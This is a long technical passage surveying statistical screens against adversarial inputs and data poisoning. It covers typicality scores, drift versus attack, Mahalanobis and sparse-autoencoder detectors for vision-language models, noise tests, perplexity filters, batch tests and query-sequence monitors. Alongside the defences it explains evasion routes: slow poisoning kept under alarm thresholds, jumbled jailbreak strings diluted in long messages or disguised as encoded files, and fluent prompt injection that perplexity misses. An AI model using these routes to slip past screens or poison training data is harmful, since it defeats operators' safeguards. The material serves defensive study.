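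Part of the reason may be that the most probable outcome is not necessarily a typical one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every toss. In practice, nobody would ever see that sequence. Real sequences contain around 600 heads, because a huge number of sequences have about that many and only one is all heads.

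The same thing happens with measurements. Take 1,000 values, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and treat them as one point in 1,000 dimensions. The probability density at a point $x$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2\right)$$

where $\lVert x \rVert$ is the distance from the origin. The density is therefore highest at the origin, where every value is 0. But the squared distance of a sample is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it comes to about 1,000, and the distance is about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$. It varies little, with nearly all samples between 29.5 and 33.7. The origin has roughly $10^{217}$ times the density of a typical sample, yet practically no sample comes anywhere near it. There is simply far more room at a distance of 31.6 than close to the centre.

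Information theorists call the region where nearly all samples fall the *typical set*. *SCOPED* (2025) notes that a point can have high density and still lie outside this set. For example, if the reference data follow a high-dimensional standard Gaussian, a screen that flags only low density would give the origin the best possible score, although it resembles none of the data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Their score is

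$$\left| -\log p(x) - H \right|$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density that the model gives the input and $H$ is the average of $-\log p$ over typical inputs. In the 1,000-dimensional example, this score is 500 at the origin, while samples usually score below 45.

The published test averages $-\log p$ over a batch and compares the average with $H$. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and false alarms at about 1%, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten. It did much worse on some other datasets. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 classes, even when each batch held 150 images. A Glow model trained on faces gave CIFAR images almost the same range of probabilities as faces, so no threshold could have separated them. Every image in these batches was also unfamiliar, which made the task easier than finding one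 hostile image among legitimate ones.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes a dispute over whether generative models fail here because of typicality or because of errors in what they have learnt. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem is worst when the unfamiliar images are in some sense simpler than the training data, as house numbers are simpler than pictures of animals.

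*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) argues that even a flawless density model would not solve the problem, because density depends on how we describe the input. Suppose a machine cuts squares whose sides are equally likely to have any length from 0 to 10 centimetres. All the squares have the same density when measured by side, but large squares have a lower density than small ones when measured by area. A screen that flags low-density inputs would therefore start flagging large squares if the operator switched from side to area, even though the machine and its squares had not changed. The operator has to use some knowledge of which differences matter.

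Density scores can also penalise legitimate variation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a model that captures how common each breed is, and so rates almost any dog as 100 times more anomalous than any cat. When a class contains many kinds, its probability is divided among them, so each member looks rare even if the class is common. A poodle's low probability is accurate but irrelevant to an operator who wants to detect other species.

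### Telling drift from attack

Legitimate inputs can change over time, so when the data shift, the operator has to decide whether the cause is natural drift or tampering. The US National Security Agency published guidance on this, *AI Data Security*, in May 2025 with CISA (the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the guidance, slow, gradual changes are more likely to come from drift and abrupt, dramatic ones from an attacker, because attackers often want quick and significant results.

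The guidance's own examples of drift fit the rule badly. One is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would suddenly raise every recorded distance by 61%. Another is a company merger, after which employees start opening files they never used before, which a security system may mistake for an intrusion. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) notes that power grid measurements can shift gradually or abruptly when the load changes.

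Input data can drift abruptly, gradually or incrementally with no attacker involved. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) treats abrupt drift, in which the distribution changes all at once, as one of the standard kinds. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one takes over, as when a clinic replaces its heart monitors one at a time. In incremental drift, a single pattern changes continuously, as when a sensor slowly loses its calibration.

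The NSA says only what is more likely, so abruptness could still be useful evidence. Its usefulness depends on how often each cause produces a sudden change. If a system undergoes 20 abrupt but legitimate changes a year, from causes such as software updates and new equipment, and one abrupt attack, about 5% of its abrupt changes are attacks. The operator should investigate all 21 without assuming that each is hostile.

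Treating gradual change as legitimate is risky because an attacker can choose to go slowly. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when the average of some measurement moves by more than half a standard deviation from one week to the next. An attacker who adds enough poisoned examples to move the average by a tenth of a standard deviation each week can shift it by three standard deviations in 30 weeks without triggering the alarm. If the operator instead compares each week with a fixed sample from before the attack, the alarm goes off in week 6. But legitimate drift of a twentieth of a standard deviation a week would also trigger it, in week 11.

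Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, warn about this sort of gradual poisoning in systems that learn continuously. Their experiments poisoned a fixed share of the training data in each run, so they do not show how well monitors detect a slow increase, but they do show that drift alarms are an unreliable sign of poisoning. The researchers trained several models on network traffic from household devices and counted the alarms from a common drift detector, which monitors the model's errors. For one model, the detector raised 13 alarms both on clean data and after the researchers changed 40% of the labels. For another, it raised no alarms on clean data, 24 when 40% of the examples contained added noise, and none when all of them did.

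In the case of the 13 alarms, the model's accuracy was 94.2% both times, and its other scores are what one would expect if it gave every input the most common label. Changing 40% of the labels at random may have left the same label the most common, so the model kept making the same errors. A detector that monitors errors cannot detect poisoning that doesn't change them.

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that researchers designed most drift detectors without considering attackers. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who inject poisoned data during a genuine shift, which slows the system's adjustment to it. An operator who correctly identifies the shift as genuine might accept the poisoned data along with it.

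Some drift leaves the inputs looking the same. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes a change in how often familiar behaviour occurs from a change in what the behaviour means. For example, customers who once wanted a shop's newsletter may come to regard it as spam. If the newsletter hasn't changed, a spam filter will become less accurate while an input screen finds nothing unusual.

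One way to separate drift from attack is to change part of an input and measure how much the model's output changes. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) did this for inputs that carry a backdoor trigger in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. They replaced some of an input's most important values with values from a randomly chosen malicious example. They expected that enough replacement would damage the trigger, and the model would stop giving the answer the attacker wanted. A legitimate but unfamiliar input has no trigger to damage, so its output should change less.

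The researchers tested the method on models that sort network traffic into benign and malicious. To imitate drift, they left one application's traffic out of the training data. When that application was Gmail, the model's output changed by about 225% on average for inputs with the trigger, by about 150% for Gmail traffic, and by 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. An earlier detector tested on the same problem caught 96% of the backdoored inputs but misjudged 32% of inputs overall, mostly by flagging benign traffic. Its error rate rose to 72% when the researchers added the unfamiliar Gmail traffic.

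These results are encouraging but small in scale, with averages over 50 samples of each kind. Yudin and colleagues found that their method worked best with a threshold between 140% and 160%, and the Gmail average falls inside that range, so quite a lot of legitimate Gmail traffic could be misclassified. The method is also designed to detect backdoors, so it may miss an attacker who sends natural errors without planting a trigger.

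Drift detectors can catch some attacks by accident. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, modified malicious files so that a malware classifier would accept them, then tested whether two drift detectors would flag them. Larger changes fooled the classifier more often, with the success rate on one collection of Windows files rising from about 78% for the smallest changes to 100% for the larger ones. One of the detectors, CADE, scores a file by its distance from the centre of each known class. The largest changes moved files so far from ordinary harmless software that CADE flagged them as drifted, so past a certain size, bigger changes made the attack as a whole less successful.

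The other detector, Transcendent, measures a file's distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, and treats files far from it as normal. A heavily modified file can lie far on the harmless side, so that Transcendent treats it as normal while CADE flags it as unusual. So whether a hostile file counts as unusual can depend on which distance the designer chose.

Yang and colleagues assume that neither detector makes the final decision. In most of their tests, an analyst inspects the 500 most drifted files and blocks the malicious ones. For the Windows collection, those 500 were about 8% of the 6,212 files from a single month.

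Operators can also look outside the data for an explanation. The NSA guidance recommends keeping a signed record of where data came from and who changed it. If distances jump by 61% on the day an engineer switched a data source from miles to kilometres, operators will find the cause faster by checking the record than by testing the numbers.

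## Statistics that separate perturbed inputs from natural ones

Being unusual is weak evidence of an attack, so researchers have looked for more specific traces, most of which come from the way attackers make adversarial perturbations. An image fitted to one model's weaknesses may produce values inside the model that natural photographs rarely produce, or the model's answer may change easily when random noise is added to the image. Attacks on text and attacks that use long series of queries can leave other traces. A statistic can only catch attacks that leave the trace it measures, and some legitimate inputs show the same trace.

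### Distance in a model's internal features

Each layer of a neural network turns an image into a new list of numbers, called features. A perturbation that changes each pixel value by 8 steps out of 255 may be hard to distinguish from camera noise. But to change the model's answer, it has to substantially change the features in the last layer, because the model computes its answer from them. A screen can therefore compare an input's features with those of the reference data.

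Straight-line distance is a poor way to do this, because honest inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced in 1936, corrects for the difference. Its square is

$$D^2(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (\phi(x) - \mu)$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of features for input $x$, $\mu$ is the average list in the reference data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, the calculation is simple: square each feature's departure from its average, divide by that feature's variance, and add up the results.

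Take two uncorrelated features that both average 0, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the average in straight-line distance. Their scores are

$$\frac{2^2}{4} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{2^2}{0.25} = 16$$

A departure of 2 is one standard deviation for the feature with the larger variance, so (2, 0) scores 1. It is four standard deviations for the other feature, so (0, 2) scores 16. If the reference data are normally distributed, about 61% of legitimate inputs score above 1, but only about one in 3,000 scores above 16. A threshold of 9.2 would flag 1% of legitimate inputs, and it would pass (2, 0) and flag (0, 2).

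For a classifier, designers usually compute a separate average for each class and score an input by its distance from the nearest one. With a single average, the screen would measure both cats and lorries from a point between them, where there may be no legitimate inputs.

The method assumes that an attack moves the features in a direction in which legitimate inputs hardly vary. It tolerates changes in other directions, even when an attacker causes them. It may also reject legitimate variation that is missing or rare in the reference data. If only one reference photograph in a thousand shows a snow-covered sign, snow will add very little to the estimated variance, and the next snowy sign may score as high as an attack.

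Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data. A layer with 64 features has 2,080 different variances and covariances, and a layer with 2,048 features has over two million. With fewer reference inputs than features, the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse, so the designer has to simplify it before computing any score. Errors in the small variances distort the score most, because the formula divides by them. If a feature's true variance is 0.25 but the estimate is 0.05, a legitimate departure of 1 will score 20 instead of 4.

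### A sparse-autoencoder detector

A more recent detector also uses internal features, but first converts them into a much longer list in which most entries are zero. It does this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's features from only a few nonzero entries. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this method to detect attacks on vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. These attacks perturb an image so that the model describes something else.

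The researchers attached their detector, SAEgis, to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an openly available model. Each autoencoder has 32,768 entries, of which 64 are active for any one image token (a small patch of the picture). They built the detector in four steps:

1. They ran 800 legitimate and 100 attacked images through the model, and scored each entry on each image by multiplying its strongest activation by $\log(1 + k)$, where $k$ is the number of tokens on which it was active.
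2. They subtracted each entry's average score on legitimate images from its average on attacked ones, and kept the 256 entries with the largest differences.
3. For any new image, they counted how many of those 256 entries were active on each token, and averaged the count over the image's tokens.
4. They set the threshold so that 2% of another 100 legitimate images exceeded it.

Written out, the count in the third step is

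$$N(x) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{i=1}^{256} \mathbf{1}\big(a_{i,t}(x) > 0\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of image tokens, $a_{i,t}(x)$ is the activation of entry $i$ on token $t$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

SAEgis is a trained detector because it uses labelled attacks to choose entries, although it needs only legitimate images to set the threshold. The researchers also tested a true anomaly score, the autoencoder's error in reproducing the features, and found a negligible difference between legitimate and attacked images. The attacked images did, however, activate a recognisable set of entries.

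The stronger version of SAEgis averages the counts from three layers: two early ones, which respond to features such as texture and edges, and the one that passes the picture to the language part of the model. The paper reports precision (the share of flagged images that were attacked) and recall (the detection rate). Because every test used 100 legitimate and 100 attacked images, these two figures determine the number of false rejections. The table shows the results for FOA-Attack, a 2025 attack.

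| Images used to build the detector | Images used to test it | Legitimate images flagged (of 100) | Attacked images flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition photographs | Competition photographs | 1 | 100 |
| Everyday photographs | Everyday photographs | 2 | 99 |
| Medical images | Medical images | 5 | 92 |
| Competition photographs | Medical images | 1 | 92 |
| Everyday photographs | Medical images | 2 | 93 |
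| Medical images | Competition photographs | 22 | 100 |
| Medical images | Everyday photographs | 16 | 99 |

The detector still caught nearly all the attacks on new kinds of image, but when it moved from medical images to photographs, it wrongly flagged 22 of 100 legitimate images, well above the 2% target. With so few images, the true rate could be from about 15% to 31%. The single-layer version did worse, flagging 41 of 100 legitimate medical images in one test with an older attack. The paper says its threshold ensures that at most 2% of clean images are flagged, but that can hold only if new images resemble those used to set the threshold.

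Simpler detectors failed more badly on the same change of domain. One compares an image's ordinary features with the averages for legitimate and attacked images. When the researchers built it on medical images and tested it on everyday photographs, it caught every FOA-Attack image but also flagged 96 of the 100 legitimate photographs. PIP, an earlier detector that uses the model's attention patterns, falsely rejected only about 2 legitimate photographs but caught just 28 attacks.

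SAEgis wrongly flagged legitimate images from the new domain because they activated more of the 256 entries. An operator who can collect such images could use them to raise the threshold. This would help if attacked images still scored higher than legitimate ones, but in some other tests the two groups' scores overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them.

One such failure came from a new attack. The researchers chose the entries using an attack from 2023, then tested the detector on two from 2025, FOA-Attack and M-Attack. The layer that feeds the language model alone caught only 28% to 58% of the attacked images. All three layers together caught 90% to 99%, with at most 2 false rejections per 100. This is encouraging, but the two newer attacks are closely related and activate almost the same entries in the earliest layer, so testing on both is little more than testing on one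 new attack. The researchers also picked the three layers using FOA-Attack and a detector moved from competition photographs to medical images, so that row of the table may overstate the detector's performance.

### How the answer changes under noise

Adversarial perturbations may also be detectable because an attacker fits them closely to one particular image. Adding random noise may disrupt that fit and move the model's output partway back to the true class. A natural image has no such perturbation, so noise should change the model's output less, and in no particular direction.

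Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, turned this idea into a test. A classifier gives every class a raw score, and its answer is the class with the highest one. Write $f_y(x)$ for the score of the class $y$ that the model picks, and $f_z(x)$ for the score of some other class $z$. The log-odds are the difference between them:

$$f_{y,z}(x) = f_z(x) - f_y(x)$$

This is negative, because $y$ has the higher score. The screen adds random noise $\eta$ to the input and measures how far the log-odds move:

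$$g_{y,z}(x, \eta) = f_{y,z}(x + \eta) - f_{y,z}(x)$$

Some movement is normal. Noise might bring honest pictures of dogs closer to "cat" than to "lorry", for example. The test therefore subtracts the average movement $\mu_{y,z}$ for legitimate images with that pair of classes, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma_{y,z}$, and averages over many samples of noise:

$$\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\eta\!\left[\frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}\right]$$

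Every pair of classes has its own threshold $\tau_{y,z}$. The screen flags the input if $\bar{g}_{y,z}(x)$ reaches the threshold for any alternative class $z$.

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat so that the model gives "dog" a score of 9 and "cat" a score of 6. The log-odds of cat against dog are 6 − 9 = −3. When noise is added to the image, they average −1, a movement of 2. If the movement for natural dog photographs averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised score is (2 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 4.5, and a threshold of 3 would flag the image. A natural dog photograph that moved from −3 to −2.6 would score 0.5 and would not be flagged.

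On CIFAR-10, with an attack limit of 8/255, Roth and colleagues' test caught 99.1% of attacked images for the most accurate of three classifiers and flagged 0.2% of legitimate ones. For the two less accurate classifiers, it caught 95.0% and 93.8% of attacked images and flagged 0.8% and 1.4% of legitimate ones. Attacks at 8/255 are fairly easy to detect, but the test also worked at the smaller limit of 2/255 on five ImageNet classifiers. It caught at least 99.6% of attacked images for all five, and false rejections ranged from 0.3% to 1.9%.

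The test did worse against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier instead of using a fixed limit on the size of the change. It caught 91.6% of those images at a false-rejection rate of 4.8%. These results date from 2019, and attackers who account for the noise do considerably better.

The class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most is also a guess at the true class. A small additional classifier trained on these scores recovered the right label for many flagged images. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 2.6% to 92.7% for the best classifier, while accuracy on legitimate images fell from 96.2% to 96.0%. Noise alone raised the probability of the true class, but generally not enough to make it the model's top prediction.

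Roth and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were slightly farther from the nearest class boundary than natural ones, at an average distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so closeness to a boundary does not by itself explain why noise can push them back across it. The attacked images differed from natural ones in the direction noise moved them. Each attacked image was also much closer to its own original than to any other image, which may be why noise tended to push it back towards the original class.

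### Perplexity for text

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where each $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If four tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the perplexity would be about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four or five equally likely tokens.

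Low probability is a poor sign of attack in images, but it is a better sign of one attack on language models. In this attack, an automated search looks for a string of tokens that makes the model answer a request it would normally refuse. If the search rewards only success, the string it finds is usually a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Language models assign such strings very low probability, so flagging high perplexity can detect them.

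An attacker can hide such a string in a long message. Suppose a string of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 5,000, and ordinary messages have a perplexity of 20. If the string follows 20 tokens of ordinary text, the whole message has a perplexity of about 316, which is easy to notice. If it follows 200 tokens, the perplexity of the whole message is only 33.

A screen can avoid this by scoring the message in windows. If it splits the 220 tokens into 11 windows of 20, the last window will still score 5,000. But a legitimate message then has 11 chances to exceed the threshold. If each window has a 1% chance and the windows are independent, the screen will flag about 10% of legitimate messages of that length. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a threshold that only about one in 1,100 windows from legitimate messages exceeds.

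Plenty of legitimate text is also hard to predict. Compressed scripts, encryption keys and encoded files look almost random, though ordinary source code may be quite predictable to a model trained on a lot of code. A model trained on little Welsh or Yoruba will usually predict those languages badly. Part numbers, chemical names and hurried typing can also be hard to predict. Scores for very short messages vary a lot because one surprising word has a large effect on the average.

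As with the Welsh road signs, false rejections can all fall on one group. If 20 of 1,000 legitimate messages contain encoded files and these have the highest perplexities, a threshold that rejects 1% of legitimate messages will reject half of those 20 and none of the others. The operator could set a separate threshold for each kind of text, such as Welsh or code, but an attacker could then evade the screen by putting a jumbled string inside something that looks like an encoded file.

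Perplexity is of little use against prompt injection in fluent language. A sentence recommending a candidate for interview, for example, is easy to predict whoever wrote it. Attackers can also make an automated search favour fluent strings, which removes the high perplexity that the screen looks for.

### Comparing a batch with the reference data

To compare batches with the reference data, Grosse and colleagues used a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that says how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they get farther apart. For reference inputs $x$ and $x'$ and new inputs $y$ and $y'$, the squared discrepancy is

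$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(x, x')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(y, y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(x, y)]$$

The calculation adds the average similarity within the reference data to the average similarity within the new batch, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If all three averages are 0.6, the result is 0, as expected for two samples from the same source. If the average between the two drops to 0.4 and the others stay at 0.6, the result is 0.4.

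Random differences between samples mean that the result is rarely exactly 0, so the screen needs a threshold. A *permutation test* provides one without any examples of attacks:

1. Compute the discrepancy between the reference data and the new batch.
2. Mix all the inputs together, deal them out at random into two groups of the original sizes, and compute the discrepancy again.
3. Repeat the shuffling, say 99 times.
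4. Flag the batch if no more than four of the 99 shuffled results are as large as the real one.

If the batch comes from the same source as the reference data, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so the test has at most a 5% chance of flagging the batch.

Grosse and colleagues applied several early attacks to handwritten digits, Android apps and medical measurements, for a total of 11 combinations of data and attack. For each combination, they looked for the smallest batch of attacked inputs that the test flagged in all 200 repetitions. Batches of 50 or fewer were enough in nine combinations, and one needed 100. Even 500 inputs were not enough for the last, an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit. The test flagged about 5% of legitimate batches, as intended.

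Two of the nine successes could have been achieved without statistics. The Android data recorded each property of an app as 0 or 1, and two of the attacks produced values in between. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks are simple to detect. A validation rule that accepts only 0 and 1 would have caught every input with such a value, without needing a batch of inputs.

Harmless changes could also produce large discrepancies. Over samples of 1,000 digits, the discrepancy was about 0.1 for unmodified images and 0.6 for the attack that changed it most. Subsampling the images raised it to 2.2, and mirroring them raised it to 0.3, slightly more than a mild version of one attack did.

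They retrained the classifiers with an extra class for attacked examples, so that each classifier could also detect individual attacked inputs. On handwritten digits, this caught over 99% of images from one attack and 84% from another. Accuracy on legitimate inputs fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8% on digits, and from about 95.4% to 93.4% on the medical data.

### Spread and sensitivity in small batches

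The maximum mean discrepancy is most sensitive to a shift in the average of the features. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *USAD* that attacks often change other properties of the features more than their average. Their method combines two statistics computed from the features in the classifier's last hidden layer.

*Variance discrepancy* compares how widely the features spread. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread $V$ of a group is 1 minus the average similarity between different members, and the statistic is

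$$\text{VD} = (V_{\text{reference}} - V_{\text{batch}})^2$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 in the reference data and 0.3 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.7, and the statistic is 0.09. A batch can differ in spread from the reference data even if the average input is the same in both.

*Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy* adds random noise to each input 200 times, records the features each time, and computes their covariance matrix, which describes how much the noise moves the features and in which directions. It then applies the maximum mean discrepancy to these matrices instead of the features.

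USAD puts the two results in a list $T$ and computes

$$T^\top \, \hat{\Sigma}^{-1} \, T$$

where $\hat{\Sigma}$ describes how the two results vary together when both groups are legitimate. This has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, measured from zero, and for the same reason: it gives less weight to a statistic that fluctuates a lot anyway. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues justify the noise statistic partly by saying that attacked images tend to lie near the boundary between classes, whereas Roth and colleagues measured them slightly farther from it than natural images. Both could be right for different attacks, since a very small perturbation may barely cross the boundary and a large one can go well past it. The statistic can be used in either case, because it detects any difference in how images respond to noise.

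In the main experiment, every image in the batch was a CIFAR-10 photograph attacked with a limit of 4/255. The researchers set the false-alarm rate (the share of legitimate batches flagged) at 5%. USAD flagged nearly all batches of ten, compared with 75% for the best competing method and 29% for a recent version of the maximum mean discrepancy. Subtler attacks were harder to detect. At 1/255, the variance statistic alone flagged only 26% of batches of 50 images made with the standard RobustBench attack, and the noise statistic flagged 22%.

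Few real batches would consist entirely of attacks, so the test batches mixed attacked images with legitimate ones. The perturbation limit was 8/255, and there were 100 reference images. The table shows how often USAD flagged the batches.

| Share of the batch that is hostile | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

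When 1% of the inputs were hostile, USAD flagged 6% to 9% of batches of 100 or more, hardly above the 5% expected with no attack at all. Larger batches helped less than one might expect because the reference data stayed the same size. The strength of the evidence depends on an effective sample size,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{n + m}$$

for $n$ reference inputs and a batch of $m$. With 100 reference images, raising the batch from 50 to 1,000 raises this from 33 to 91, and no batch could take it past 100. According to Zhou and colleagues, halving the hostile share requires about four times the effective sample, so an operator who wants to find rare attacks needs much more reference data as well as bigger batches.

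Combining the two statistics does not always help. In an experiment with perturbations of size 4/255 and batches of 50 inputs, 20% of them adversarial, the variance statistic flagged 78% of batches on its own and USAD flagged 35%. The combination was more useful against an attacker who knew the test.

A legitimate change in the inputs can also trigger these tests. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs in the same ten classes. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of legitimate batches, the noise statistic flagged 7.8% of CIFAR-10.1 batches and the variance statistic flagged 9.8%. When Zhou and colleagues raised the thresholds until only 1% of these harmless batches exceeded them, both statistics still caught over 99% of fully attacked batches at 4/255. An operator could raise the thresholds in the same way, but only for a harmless change they already have examples of.

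### What a batch test cannot decide

Flagging a batch does not show which inputs are hostile, so the operator has to decide about the batch as a whole. If five of 50 inputs are hostile, rejecting the batch also rejects 45 legitimate inputs, while accepting it admits all five attacks. The 5% false-alarm rate also applies to batches, so a service that tests 10,000 legitimate inputs a day in 200 batches of 50 would have about ten false alarms. Those ten batches contain 500 legitimate inputs, which the operator would have to reject, delay or examine in some other way.

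Using a batch of one does not solve the problem. The variance statistic measures similarity between different members of a batch, so it is undefined for a single input. The usual estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy also needs at least two new inputs.

Zhou and colleagues show how to divide their statistics into a contribution from each input, so that a reviewer could start with the largest. Their guarantee does not cover this ranking, and an unperturbed photograph could easily contribute more than a perturbed one. A test on individual inputs could follow the batch test, but it would have its own false rejections. Batch tests are better suited to deciding when to investigate or when to switch on a slower, more resource-intensive check.

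### Sequences of similar queries

An attacker without a copy of the model may have to query it to learn how it behaves, often with tens of thousands of slightly different versions of one image. A screen that stores past queries can look for this pattern.

Honest users also send similar images, so similarity between queries is not enough to identify an attack. A fixed security camera, for instance, produces thousands of nearly identical pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) also look for a trend in the model's confidence from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on the model's earlier answers, so confidence tends to follow such a trend. They expect no such trend in the answers to honest queries.

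The screen adds a secret random number to each image's pixel values, then rounds them. The secret number makes the result harder for an attacker to predict. The screen then picks random strips of the rounded image, compares them with strips from earlier queries, and groups queries with enough matching strips into the same sequence.

Once a sequence reaches 15 queries, the screen takes the model's confidence in the class it gave the first query and follows that confidence through the sequence. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard check for correlation over time:

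$$Q = n(n+2) \sum_{k=1}^{h} \frac{r_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of queries, $r_k$ is the correlation between each confidence value and the one $k$ queries earlier, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. Suppose the test uses only neighbouring queries ($h = 1$) in a sequence of 15. A correlation of 0.6 gives $Q$ = 6.6, and a value at least this large would occur about 1% of the time if there were no trend. A correlation of 0.3 gives $Q$ = 1.6, for which the probability is about 20%. The screen flags a sequence when this probability is below 2.5%, so it would flag the first sequence and pass the second.

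For each of five kinds of attack, the researchers hid the first 50 queries among 5,000 unrelated images and 2,000 camera stills. On average, the screen found nearly all the attack queries, with a false-positive rate of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The highest false-positive rate for any one attack was 9%, on ImageNet. Blacklight, an earlier screen that relies on similarity alone, found 91% of the attack queries on ImageNet with a false-positive rate of 42%, mostly because of the camera stills. Tuning Blacklight removed the false positives but reduced detection to 54%.

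The 6% is hard to interpret because Lee and colleagues describe the false-positive rate in one place as the share of harmless queries that the screen flags, and in another as the share of flagged queries that were harmless. With 7,000 harmless queries and 50 hostile ones, the first definition would mean 420 false rejections and the second about three. The second cannot be quite right as written, because they also define the detection rate as a share of flagged queries, and the two figures would then have to add up to 100%.

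In another, clearer test, the researchers prepared 300 harmless sequences of 50 queries each: 100 of random images, 100 of one image with different random noise, and 100 of successive camera stills. The new screen flagged none of them, while Blacklight flagged every sequence of highly similar images. The result for successive stills matters because the researchers had shuffled the stills in the other experiment, which would remove any trend over time.

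Some legitimate sequences of inputs probably have a trend. As a car drives towards a camera, the model's confidence in "car" may rise steadily from frame to frame. Someone using an app to identify a plant might crop and brighten the same photograph until the app gives a sensible answer, choosing each version based on the last result, much as an attacker does.

The screen also cannot detect attackers who don't need to send many queries. In the SAEgis experiments, for example, the attacker perturbs an image using models they already have and sends only the finished image to the target, so there is no sequence of queries to examine.

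## Removing suspicious examples from training data

A developer who screens a training set for poisoned examples seldom has a separate sample known to be clean, since anyone with a large one would train on that instead. The developer therefore has to use the training set as its own reference data, and any poisoned examples in it distort the averages and variances that the screen uses to detect them.

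Removing an example also changes the model. A screen on a running model's inputs that wrongly rejects a photograph of a snow-covered sign leaves one driver without an answer. But if a developer wrongly removes the few such photographs from the training set, the finished model may misread snowy signs for every driver, with no error message.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, describe how most removal rules work. The developer summarizes the whole training set, for example by averaging each class, and uses the summary to give every example an anomaly score. The developer then discards a fixed share of each class, such as the 5% with the highest scores, and trains on the rest.

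If a screening rule discards a fixed share of each class, its false-rejection rate depends on how many examples the attacker has poisoned. For example, if a class has 1,000 examples and the rule discards 50, it removes 20 legitimate examples when 30 are poisoned and it catches them all, but 50 when none are poisoned.

### Distance from the class centre, and along the line between centres

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study two simple rules for data with two classes. Write $\mu_y$ for the average of the examples labelled $y$, and $\mu_{-y}$ for the average of the other class. The sphere rule keeps an example $x$ if it lies within a radius $r_y$ of its own class centre:

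$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2 \le r_y$$

The slab rule measures departure only along the line that joins the two centres, and keeps the example if

$$\left| \langle x - \mu_y,\; \mu_y - \mu_{-y} \rangle \right| \le s_y$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose emails are described by two measurements, with legitimate mail centred at (0, 0) and spam at (4, 0). Two emails labelled legitimate lie at (3, 0) and (0, 3). The sphere rule treats them alike because both are 3 away from the legitimate centre. The slab score multiplies an email's displacement along the line between the two centres by the distance between those centres, which gives 3 × 4 = 12 for the first email and 0 × 4 = 0 for the second. The first email lies most of the way to the spam centre, which suggests a wrong label, while the second is unusual only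 in a measurement that doesn't separate the two centres.

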